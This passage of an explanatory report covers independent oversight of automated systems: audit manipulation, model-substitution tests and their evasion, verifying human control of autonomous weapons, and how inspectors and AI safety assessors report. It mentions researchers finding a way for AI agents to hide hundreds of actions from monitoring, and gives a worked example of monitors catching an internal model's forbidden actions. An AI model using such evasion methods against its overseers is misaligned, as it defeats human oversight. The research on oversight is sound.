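The information an auditor needs to interpret a second source must also be independent of the operator. An auditor who guesses gender from names will see some mismatches even when the operator is honest, and needs to know how many to expect. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if the operator supplies this figure, it can set it high enough to hide manipulation, which makes the check worthless. An auditor should take the figure from a census or a similar source.

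An operator can sometimes cheat an audit by changing very few answers. Godinot and colleagues calculate that the operator has to change at least (true gap − permitted gap) × (size of the smaller group) answers. If an audit of 400 people has two groups of 200, and the true gap is 0.01 above the limit, changing two answers is enough. If the auditor has planted five questions with known answers, and the operator fails to recognise 80% of such questions, the auditor would catch the two changes only about 2% of the time by the researchers' formula.

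The proposed remedy is to hide from the operator which answers the auditor checks. The operator answers a much larger set of questions and commits to those answers. The auditor then retrieves a random part of them by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that lets someone fetch an item from a database without its owner learning which one. Since the operator doesn't know which answers will be checked, it has to adjust many more of them, and the planted questions are more likely to expose it.

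In calculations for three datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. For a set of online posts where the smallest group made up about 8%, the chance stayed very small even with 50 planted questions. The calculations assume an operator that wants to be fairly sure of passing. An operator willing to risk failing could change fewer answers and would be harder to catch.

Hiding the selection wouldn't stop an operator from answering the whole set with a special, fairer model. The auditor would need known answers from the ordinary channel to detect that. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) considers another defence, in which the auditor has private data on what answers to expect. An operator that changes as few answers as possible may then produce a set of answers that looks fair but that the auditor finds implausible.

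Operators can also cheat after the audit. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) derives lower bounds on how much a company can alter its decisions once it has a certificate. The company can manipulate any case the auditor didn't check, and each additional check helps less than the one before. Unless the auditor can certify nearly all the cases a company might manipulate, some manipulation is unavoidable. The analysis covers one-off certificates, so it also supports repeating audits.

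Access to a model's internals would help with some of these problems. In Goyal and colleagues' tampering experiment, for example, auditors who saw only the final answers did no better than guessing.

### Matching logs with people's accounts

Observers can look for known complaints in the log to test whether it is complete, and contact the people concerned in log entries to test whether the entries are true. A secure record lets observers detect later changes, but it doesn't reveal incidents that the operator never recorded or recorded wrongly.

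Comparing two incomplete lists can also give an estimate of how many cases are missing from both. Suppose an operator's log contains 300 wrongful refusals, an advice charity's list contains 80, and 20 are on both. The log then contains a quarter of the charity's cases. If it also contains a quarter of all cases, the total is about 1,200, of which about 840 are on neither list.

This method works only if being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other. People who complain to the charity probably also complain to the operator, in which case the true total is higher than the estimate. In 2003, Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission used a more elaborate version to estimate that about 69,000 people had died or disappeared in the country's internal conflict, from lists naming about 24,000. A later reanalysis put the total nearer 48,000. An observer who uses this method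 should publish a range.

In Britain's Post Office scandal, officials trusted logs over people. From 1999, the Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, made by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office usually blamed the sub-postmaster who ran the branch. Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, many of whom said the figures were wrong.

In 2019 a High Court judge found that faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could have caused shortfalls in branch accounts. The evidence included Fujitsu's internal list of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing. An observer could have noticed the pattern much earlier by comparing complaints from different branches and asking for the error list.

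People's accounts can be wrong as well. A claimant may misremember a date or leave out an embarrassing detail, so a single contradiction between a person's account and a log is weak evidence that the log is wrong. If 30 people who have never met describe the same fault and none of their cases appear in the log, the log is more likely to be wrong than they are. This check takes a lot of work, mainly because somebody has to find those people and spend an hour with each.

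### Is this the software in use?

An observer who has examined one copy of a program can check whether the live copy matches it by comparing their hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Changing a single character of a file almost certainly changes its hash. The comparison should include the settings, because the same program with a different threshold can refuse many more people.

Agents of Nevada's gambling regulator compare the software in casinos' slot machines with approved copies. Inspectors need checking too. In the 1990s one of the regulator's own technicians, Ronald Harris, used his position to rig machines.

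On an operator's server, the observer usually has to get the hash from the operator's computer, which a dishonest operator could set to report the expected one. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that can certify which program it is running. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that running a small language model in one reduced its output by about 15% when it handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 requests at once. With this technology, the observer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator, and the operator has to agree to install it.

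For a simple model such as DWP's, an observer could keep a few hundred invented requests and their scores from the day of the examination. Running the requests again later should normally give exactly the same scores. A large language model's answers to the same request vary, so observers need a statistical test to tell whether an interface is using the stated model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed the test that much of the later work builds on. They sent the same 25 prompts to an online service and to a reference copy of the model, and collected about ten answers per prompt from each. They compared pairs of answers position by position. If two answers from the same source match more often than answers from different sources, the sources probably differ. They also repeatedly compared the reference copy with itself to see how large a difference chance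 alone could produce.

In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had altered a model, for example by compressing it to save money or adding a hidden watermark to its text. It nearly always detected a swap for an entirely different model, but it detected only about three in four swaps between closely related models. The researchers then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

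A difference doesn't prove cheating, since compression or a programming error would also cause one. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its services passed every test. The researchers disclose this connection and say the company did not see the results before publication. They also published their code and a million model outputs, so sceptics can check much of the work.

Cai and colleagues found several ways around such tests. Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance when a compressed model answered just 20% of the requests and the real one answered the rest. An operator could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Asking a model for its name doesn't help, because an operator can usually make it claim another name with a hidden instruction.

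Honest services are also hard to verify. Cai and colleagues set several services to always choose the most likely next word, but the services' answers still never exactly matched those of a local copy. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for honest variation. It measures how surprising each answer would be coming from the claimed model. A different setting at an honest provider tends to shift all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. The method corrects for the common shift, then counts the answers that are still very unusual.

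The company tested the method on 26 services it judged honest, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% for any service. It then simulated operators that secretly used another model for 10% of requests. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting this in 13 of 16 set-ups. The company also recalibrated two older tests, including Gao and colleagues', to tolerate the same honest variation. Neither detected any of the 10% substitutions it was tried on.

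In one set-up, *API-TAIL* also missed the 10% substitution every time, even with 400 requests. The substitute was an older release of the claimed model, served from its developer's own platform. The company tested its own product against its own adaptations of rival methods, so an independent comparison would be useful.

The test in *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses even less material, identifying models from single-token answers. It works because language models are bad at choosing at random, and each has its own bias towards certain numbers.

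An audit by Zhang and colleagues shows why researchers should care whether resellers provide the AI models they advertise. Academic papers had used 17 of these resellers, and the team tested 24 model offerings from three of them. Eleven of the 24 failed an identity check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official channel, while the resellers' versions answered only about 37% correctly. The team cautions that a match with another model is evidence of substitution but not proof, and that a pass applies only to the period of the test.

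A model can also change without being swapped for another. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) separates the question of which model an interface serves from whether that model has changed since last month. A provider may in good faith consider an updated model the same one, even though an old evaluation no longer describes it.

Without a reference copy, an observer can more easily test whether a system has changed than whether it is the real one. Gao and colleagues' method also works with answers recorded earlier from the same interface, so a council could record a few hundred answers on the day of its review and repeat the queries every month. If the comparison showed a change, the council could ask the operator what had changed. But if the interface was already giving scripted answers on the day of the review, the comparison would only show that the script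 had stayed the same.

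## Observing autonomous weapons in war

A strike by an autonomous weapon is hard for an observer to examine because the weapon may destroy itself in the strike and the army that fired it keeps the records. An observer who doubts an answer from a benefits system, by contrast, can send the same query again later.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a person switches the weapon on, and its sensors then trigger a strike when they detect something that fits a general profile, such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore doesn't know in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. The weapon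 doesn't have to contain any AI. Landmines meet the definition, as do some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target.

The definition excludes software that recommends targets to a person, as well as a drone that only steers itself or stays locked on to a target somebody has picked.

Software that only makes recommendations can still contribute to terrible mistakes. On 28 February 2026, the first day of US and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile destroyed a school in Minab. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation that blamed Maven, an AI-driven intelligence platform used by the Pentagon. Maven had reportedly processed old data that still listed the school as a military compound. If this second-hand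 account is right, the weapon was not autonomous in the ICRC's sense, because people decided to fire it. Only American records could show whether those people checked the data.

### What an observer can find after a strike

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remains and injuries | How many people died, often who they were, and sometimes the kind of weapon | Whether anyone had chosen them as the target |
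| Damage to buildings and ground | The direction of the attack and the rough size of the warhead | Whether the weapon hit what it was aimed at |
| Witnesses | The time, the number of drones, and whether soldiers were nearby | Whether an operator was watching |
| Wreckage | The type of weapon, its maker and its parts, and perhaps a flight log | Whether a person or a computer selected the target, and on which data |

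A dispute about Libya concerned whether a person had controlled an attack. In March 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) reports that the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied this use but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology. A Kargu-2 controlled by a person could have left the same wreckage and led to the same witness accounts. In newer wars, public information still does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026).

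A weapon's behavior can suggest whether a person is controlling it. A drone that reacts within a fraction of a second probably didn't wait for a person. Hundreds of drones that adapt together to events on the ground would need more operators than an army is likely to have. But Kallenborn notes that drones following pre-programmed GPS routes can look similar from below, so an observer should look for changes of course that nobody could have planned.

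### Examining recovered drones

Ukraine and Russia have each fielded more than a million drones and lost many, so investigators have plenty to examine. A recovered drone may contain flight logs, altitude data, images and video. Organisations such as Conflict Armament Research also trace the origins of the components.

Kallenborn suggests two tests for autonomy. A drone that apparently can't receive remote input probably operated by itself, and one without a chip designed for AI probably lacked autonomous capabilities. But a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need a radio link either, and it isn't an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense because a person chose the coordinates. A missing AI chip is good evidence that a drone can't recognise people or vehicles in video, but much weaker evidence that it isn't a simple weapon triggered by heat or movement. Finding such a chip proves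 little, since it may only help with navigation.

Military drones are harder to examine than commercial ones. They may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and investigators rarely have an intact copy for comparison. The side that was attacked usually collects the wreckage and has an interest in what the examination finds. An observer should photograph the parts where they fell and record everyone who handled them afterwards.

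### What an army's acknowledgement proves

In several wars, the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, has run a system for notifying armed forces of where aid organisations are. An organisation submits the coordinates of fixed sites, such as hospitals and warehouses. For a convoy, it submits details of the vehicles, passengers, route and times. OCHA passes this information to the armed force, which acknowledges it and should put the sites on its no-strike list.

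An acknowledgement proves that a liaison office received a message at a certain time. This is useful after an attack, because the army can't claim that nobody told it. The acknowledgement does not prove that anybody entered the coordinates correctly or passed them to the people who fire, and it is not a promise to hold fire. The army's legal duty to spare a hospital does not depend on it.

An American gunship attacked the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, killing 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières had given the US military the hospital's coordinates, most recently four days earlier, and the hospital was on the no-strike list. The US military's own investigation found that the crew had taken off early without the list, that a communications system had failed in flight, and that the crew had mistaken the hospital for a building the Taliban had seized.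 Survivors could describe the attack minute by minute, but they could not have known about these failures. Médecins Sans Frontières asked for an independent international inquiry, which never took place because the governments did not consent.

In Gaza in April 2024, Israeli drones killed seven people in a World Central Kitchen convoy whose movements the organisation had coordinated with the army. The army's inquiry found that those details had not reached the drone team, which mistook the passengers for gunmen. Australia, one of whose citizens was killed, sent a retired air chief marshal to review the inquiry. Israel showed him the drone video without the audio, so he could not hear the operators' reasons for the strikes.

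Autonomous weapons would make notification less reliable. At Kunduz and in Gaza, somebody could in principle have called off the attack after a phone call. If an aid convoy changes its route after an army has launched a weapon with no communications link, nobody can send the new route to the weapon. Before relying on an army's acknowledgement of a notification, an aid organisation should ask whether the army uses such weapons in the area, how its no-strike list is loaded into them, and how late the army can still change the list.

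### Secure records of each attack

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann have proposed a way to preserve evidence that observers can't collect on the ground. They assume a treaty that bans autonomous attacks but permits remotely controlled weapons. A state would have to be able to show that a responsible person had ordered each attack. The steps below combine the versions in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann 2013) and *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024).

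1. The state registers its remotely operated weapons with an international treaty organisation. It fits a "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software are public, to each weapon and each control console.
2. During an attack, the console records the video and data shown to the operator, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. The recording runs from just before the selection of the target until shortly after the order to fire. It also includes codes that identify the operator and the commander.
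3. The weapon separately records the launch or shot and the time.
4. The glass box calculates a hash of the console's recording and stores it with the time of the order. This hash will expose any later change to the recording.
5. The console immediately sends this hash and time to the weapon's glass box, which shows that the two were in contact. The order must be earlier than the shot, or it can't have caused it.
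6. Inspectors collect the hashes on periodic visits or through a secure connection. The state keeps the recordings.
7. Months later, the inspectors request the recordings of particular attacks, calculate the hashes again and compare them.

In the 2013 version, inspectors could request a recording only when they had enough evidence to suspect an illegal attack. Altmann's later version also lets them choose attacks at random, which is a large improvement because a careful violator leaves little evidence. If a state carried out 10,000 recorded attacks in a year, 100 of them without a human order, inspectors who opened 294 recordings at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 100. Altmann expects the delay before a request to last months, though probably not much more than a year.

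A matching hash confirms that nobody has altered the recording, but inspectors still have to judge what it shows. If an operator took less than two seconds to approve each target the computer proposed, the record would still be authentic. Gubrud and Altmann would not accept this as human control, because they want the commander to distinguish soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. Many armed forces would probably reject such a strict standard. Even so, a recording that shows how long the operator looked at the screen would give inspectors far more evidence than an army's assurance.

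The scheme also can't reveal an attack by a weapon that the state never registered. Witnesses could help, since an attack at a known time should have a matching entry in the inspectors' list. But the entries contain times but not places. In a war with as many drones as the one in Ukraine, almost every minute might have an entry, so the inspectors would have to request the recording to check the match.

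### Objections and replies

Armies will object that recordings reveal secrets. Altmann replies that a state keeps its recordings until they no longer affect the fighting, and that nobody can reconstruct a recording from its hash. Gubrud and Altmann add that a state could reveal only selected details to an inquiry. These measures protect tactical secrets fairly well, because such secrets soon lose their value. They work less well for the quality of a drone's camera, which an enemy would still like to know a year later, so inspectors might have to view the video under managed access. Altmann also claims that a leak of the inspectors' database would provide no useful intelligence. That seems slightly optimistic, because the times alone would show when and how often a state had attacked.

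When an aircraft is lost, its glass box is lost too. For weapons that destroy themselves in the attack, Altmann proposes that the weapon send its information to the control station beforehand and that the station calculate both hashes. This saves the data, but inspectors can no longer check the station against a separate record on the weapon. Altmann writes that the rules for such weapons still need work. This is probably the most urgent gap in the scheme, given how many drones armies now use only once.

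An enemy who jams a drone's radio link also cuts off the proof of human control, and armies want autonomy partly so that their weapons can keep fighting through jamming. A treaty could allow a drone to finish an attack on a target that the operator had already locked on to, provided the recording showed the moment of locking on.

An army could also change the software after an inspection. Gubrud and Altmann think checking weapons in advance therefore cannot work, because a state could install an autonomous mode within minutes of the inspectors leaving. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more hopeful. It proposes that inspectors examine only the parts of the software that control the use of force and confirm that no AI can command those parts. They would then keep a hash of the approved code and compare it with a hash of the code on later visits. They could also check which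 parts of the weapon any AI chips are connected to, or fit a monitor that detects unusual radiation when the weapon runs different code.

Limiting the inspection to a few subsystems makes it less intrusive, and code hashing would catch a crude software swap. But an army at war updates its software often, and every legitimate update changes the hash. Inspectors would have to either approve each update or accept that their hash will soon be out of date. CSET acknowledges that its proposals need more research. For now, checking attacks afterwards seems sounder, with code inspection as a supplement in peacetime.

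No army has agreed to any of this. Altmann argues that the technical obstacles are small because armies already record their remotely controlled attacks, and that the main problem is political will. He may be underestimating the engineering, since he also calls for tests of the glass boxes and a systematic study of how states might cheat. States could try the scheme without a treaty by giving their hashes to a trusted intermediary, which could later confirm that a recording is authentic. A state falsely accused of an autonomous attack could then offer the authenticated recording as evidence.

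### Who inspects under arms-control treaties

The scheme needs inspectors, and past treaties show which kinds governments have accepted. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, covers 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms-control agreements, using data from Uppsala University. In agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%). In agreements among more parties, they did so in 53% of mechanisms, while a body set up by the treaty carried out inspections in 26% and an existing outside body in 21%.

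Institutions of these two kinds ran only 21% of all mechanisms but 9 of the 13 for challenge inspections of suspected violators. The researchers conclude that an institution's credibility matters when relations are hostile. This is plausible, but the numbers are small, and part of the pattern comes from the type of agreement. Institutions run nearly half of the mechanisms in agreements among many parties, so if all 13 challenge mechanisms belong to such agreements, chance alone would give institutions about six. The data also describe what treaties allow, which governments may never use, as with challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

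Chennery and colleagues also found that institutional inspectors tend to get access to wider areas, while parties that inspect each other look more closely at particular items. Inspectors of secure records would need both kinds of access, because they would have to open a glass box on one console and also search a base for undeclared consoles. Altmann prefers an international organisation for this work, modelled on the one that inspects chemical weapons sites.

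Wan and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. They counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Some of these were American and Russian treaties under which the two rivals inspected each other, so "independent" overstates the kind of verification they had. Both analyses came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, so other researchers should check the coding before anyone relies on the exact percentages.

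Treaties can still work without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the ban on blinding lasers, which has no compliance measures. They also describe the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, run by non-governmental organisations, as the de facto verification body for the landmine treaty. But autonomous weapons could be harder to monitor than landmines, which leave physical evidence, because an autonomous drone may look exactly like a permitted one.

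### The Geneva talks of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and mines. An expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026 that set out elements for a possible agreement. The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with those elements.

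Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that the conference began with a dispute over observers' rights at the meeting. A majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Campaign groups had asked for a one-year deadline, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the wording weakened during the last night. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold favours a treaty, but CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from the United States, Russia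 and Israel.

The final decision of 21 November gives the expert group two years to develop "an instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and recalled that, in a UN committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

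None of the known texts provides for outside verification. Under the expert group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states would review the legality of their own weapons, share their methods only voluntarily, and investigate possible violations through "internal mechanisms". According to the automatic transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair shortened a paragraph in September 2026, probably the one on these investigations, to avoid interfering in "internal matters". He also removed a paragraph on manufacture and other issues. The December draft had included a rule against making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that can't comply with the laws of war. This would have been one of the easier rules to check, because inspectors can count stockpiles.

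The chair's summary of the adopted report, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, covers the definition, existing law, human control, risk reduction and accountability, but does not mention inspections. Russia said at the same meeting that each state should decide on the forms and methods of human control, which would leave inspectors without a common standard. Türkiye said on the expert group's last day that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to another automatic transcript from the United Nations. These governments have real secrets to protect, but Gubrud and Altmann designed their scheme to work without anyone sharing source code.

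Supporters of a treaty have not pressed hard for verification either. In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) listed what the ICRC thought the draft still lacked. The ICRC wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting the others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, but it did not list inspectors. It did ask governments to keep a paragraph requiring weapons to be traceable and explainable. Such a rule could oblige armies to keep records, though not to show them to outsiders.

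States that want more than the consensus process produces could leave it, as others did in 2007 to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions. Wan and colleagues describe how those states set a deadline, allowed voting, included civil society and produced a treaty that 111 states signed. The United States, Russia and China did not sign it. An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated this way would probably also lack the main producers at first, but its members could test secure records on their own drones.

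### Ethics bodies in defence ministries

The review of weapons is left to the states that build them, and a few have attached ethics bodies to their defence ministries or programmes. France's defence ethics committee, set up in 2020, has 18 civilian and military members, advises the minister and publishes opinions. In an April 2021 opinion, it rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons and accepted partly autonomous ones under conditions that keep a human commander responsible.

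The French committee defines "fully autonomous" much more narrowly than the ICRC does, covering only weapons that can change their own rules of operation and go beyond the limits people have set. A loitering munition that picks its own targets within a fixed area and time could count as partly autonomous under the French definition and autonomous under the ICRC's. The government had also ruled out fully autonomous weapons before the committee reported, so the opinion is weak evidence that the committee can stop anything.

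Britain's Ministry of Defence has an AI Ethics Advisory Panel of specialists from universities, industry, civil society and the armed forces. One of the ministry's most senior officials chairs the panel, which can only advise. It advised on the ethical principles in the ministry's 2022 policy on AI. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to extend the panel's remit to autonomous weapons and to the way the armed forces apply the principles in practice. A panel that doesn't see how soldiers use the principles can't tell whether they make any difference. The committee also wanted the ministry to publish the panel's membership, terms of reference and minutes.

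In 2019, Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE launched a forum on the Future Combat Air System, a combat aircraft project that France and Germany began and Spain later joined. The forum has brought together engineers, officials, academics, and people from churches and think tanks. It has published records of its meetings and papers on how the aircraft might use AI, for example to identify targets. Its great advantage is that engineers can still change the design, which exists mostly on paper. But Airbus, which hopes to build the aircraft, helps run the forum, and nobody has to follow the forum's advice.

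All three mainly review designs, and none has a published right to inspect the records of an actual strike. A ministry could change this without a treaty. It could let a few members with security clearance choose recordings of past attacks at random and check how long operators took to decide and what was on their screens. The members could then publish how many recordings they requested and how many the ministry withheld, without revealing anything about the attacks.

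## Reporting findings and getting a response

An oversight body's findings matter only if they reach somebody who can change the system. The body can report to the operator alone, to the operator first and the public later, or to the public with some details removed. It has to choose before the work begins, because many operators would refuse access if they expected the findings to be published.

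### The ICRC's confidential dialogue

The ICRC reports to the authorities in private. It says that at the end of a visit, its delegates tell the officials in charge what they observed, recommend changes and note the replies. Confidential written reports may follow. If nothing improves, the ICRC can go to more senior officials or quietly ask other governments to help.

The ICRC denounces violations publicly only as a last resort. Under a policy it published in 2005, the violations must be major and repeated, and delegates must have seen them or have reliable evidence of them. Private efforts must also have failed, and publicity must be in the victims' interest.

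Confidentiality gets delegates into places that few outsiders see. Aeschlimann counts 571,503 detainees whom they visited in 2004, in more than 80 countries.

When observers report confidentially, the public may not hear of serious abuse. In October 2003, ICRC delegates at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq, found detainees naked in dark, empty cells. They broke off the visit, demanded an explanation and later gave the occupying forces a confidential report. The public learned of the abuse in April 2004, from photographs that soldiers had taken. The ICRC said the authorities had acted on some of its recommendations. But the army began its criminal investigation after a soldier handed over the photographs, so he seems to have achieved more than months of private reporting.

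Speaking out may not achieve much either. In June 2007 the ICRC's president publicly accused Myanmar's military government of abuses that included forcing prisoners to carry supplies for the army. The ICRC had already lost private access to prisoners there, so it risked little by speaking out. Its delegates did not return to the country's prisons until 2013.

If a government publishes only the flattering parts of a confidential report, the ICRC reserves the right to publish the whole report. Any council could copy this protection.

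### The anti-torture committee's delayed publication

The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture belongs to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. At the end of a visit, the committee's delegation gives the government its first impressions and can ask for urgent changes. The committee then adopts a report and sends it to the government for a response. The report stays confidential until the government asks for publication. Most governments eventually do, and some have agreed to publication in advance.

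If a government refuses to cooperate or to improve conditions, the committee can make a public statement. It must hear the government's views first, and two thirds of its members must agree. The committee has used this power only about a dozen times in more than thirty years.

One of those statements, made in 2017, was about Belgium, where strikes by prison guards had repeatedly left inmates locked in their cells without basic services. In 2019, Belgium passed a law on minimum staffing during strikes. The statement probably helped, although the problem was already well known there.

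Russia is the clearest example of failure. It kept most of the committee's reports secret, and the committee's repeated public statements about torture in Chechnya did not stop the torture. In 2025 Russia passed a law to leave the treaty.

For a council that oversees software, the best default seems to be a version of this model with a fixed publication date. The operator would have perhaps six months to respond and repair the fault. The council would then publish the report, leaving out only passages that the operator gave a specific reason to withhold. This would keep most of the benefits of confidentiality, but an operator could no longer keep a report secret by never asking for its publication.

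### How AI assessors publish

An assessor at an AI company usually plans a public report from the start, and sends the company a draft so that it can correct mistakes and ask for redactions. Companies used to have more control. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers needed its approval to publish results from pre-release tests, and that it had the final say on what went into its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks.

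The terms in the table come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from METR, from CNA, and from Apollo Research's announcement as quoted by thezvi.

| Assessment in 2026 | What the company can keep out of the public report | What the assessor can disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm something that staff said |
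| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI declined |
| METR at four companies | Any non-public information about the company | Any redaction, though METR noted only those it judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
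| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring | Sensitive information, in what was already only a broad summary of a 61-page report | Nothing about the redactions without OpenAI's agreement |

The monitoring review shows why some secrecy is reasonable. The two researchers had found a way for AI agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and publishing the details before the problem was fixed would have been reckless. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI asked assessors in general for time to fix problems before publication. The request is fair if the time is limited. Researchers who find security holes in ordinary software commonly give the maker 90 days, and an assessor could agree to a similar limit.

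Apollo's rule on staff interviews is more troubling. Apollo can't publish what it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that colleagues closed a warning without reading it because a launch was near. If OpenAI won't attest to this and no record exists, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to attest to something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

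OpenAI's concern is reasonable, since a remark over lunch may be wrong or secondhand. But the ICRC asks the detainee for consent before using an interview, whereas Apollo needs the company's confirmation even if the engineer is happy to be quoted. An assessor under such a rule should ask for the relevant records soon after the conversation, while they still exist.

OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for giving assessors statements on what they learn informally, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October argue, in statements that thezvi reprints, that the arrangements make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants.

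METR began its four-company report by stating that, except where noted, companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR's judgment of what was important, and METR concedes that companies removed interesting supporting details without mention in the report. It challenged redactions only in fairly serious cases, partly to stay on good terms with the companies. Reporting the number of redactions in each chapter would give readers more information without revealing secrets.

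Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Brundage and colleagues recommend this kind of arrangement, in which boards, executives and sometimes regulators receive full reports and everyone else receives redacted ones. It ensures that someone above the managers responsible for the system sees the most serious findings, though it does little for outsiders if the committee then fails to act.

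### How a redaction changes the conclusion

Suppose an assessor tests a company's monitoring by having two AI models each attempt 20 forbidden actions. One model is public, and only the company's staff can use the other. The monitors catch 18 of the public model's attempts and 6 of the internal model's.

The agreement forbids publishing results on internal models, so the public report contains only the sentence "The monitors caught 18 of 20 forbidden actions." This is true, but a reader would conclude that the company catches nine in ten such actions. It caught three in ten for the model its own staff use.

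The assessor can prevent this mistake by adding one sentence: "We also tested an internal model, whose results we are not allowed to publish, and the figure above should not be applied to it." Readers still won't know that the internal result was 6 in 20, but they will no longer have a reason to assume it was 18. The assessor should include this sentence whatever the hidden results were. If assessors included it only when the results were bad, it would reveal that they were bad, and companies would try to forbid it.

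### The parts of a usable report

The example in the table is an invented review of a benefits department.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | How many of the requests that staff refused in March should they have approved? |
| Access obtained | 300 files that the reviewers drew at random from 6,000 refusals, and private talks with eight employees |
| Access refused | The list of features the model uses. The department said that fraudsters could exploit it. |
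| Method | Two experienced caseworkers decided each case again without seeing the first decision |
| Findings, with confidence | Staff wrongly refused 24 of the 300 requests, or 8%. The true rate for March is probably between 5% and 12%. |
| What the reviewers could not check | Whether the model contributed to the errors, and whether refusals were missing from the department's register |

The report should list refused access requests under a separate heading, because readers rarely notice what is missing. It should give the date of each request, the operator's answer and the operator's reason. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

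Reviewers should state how confident they are in each finding, since one report may contain a solid count and a tentative explanation of it. "We found no evidence of discrimination" is nearly useless unless the report also states how many cases the reviewers examined and the smallest difference they could have detected.

The operator should get a chance to correct errors of fact, but it shouldn't draft the findings. Australian officials tried to do that in the Robodebt inquiry. If the oversight body prints the operator's comments next to its own text, as the anti-torture committee does, readers can see who wrote what.

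### When the observer saw only what the operator prepared

An observer may have to report on a visit where the operator chose everything. The ICRC's report on Theresienstadt described such a visit as if it had been an ordinary inspection. The paragraph below, about another invented visit, avoids this:

> On 3 March we watched staff at one office handle 40 requests. The department chose the office, the staff and the requests. We asked to select cases ourselves and to speak with staff in private, but the department refused both, citing data protection. We saw no wrongful refusals among the 40 requests. Because we did not choose them, we cannot estimate how often wrongful refusals occur, at this office or elsewhere. We have reached no conclusion on whether the system treats applicants fairly, and nobody should cite this visit as evidence that it does.

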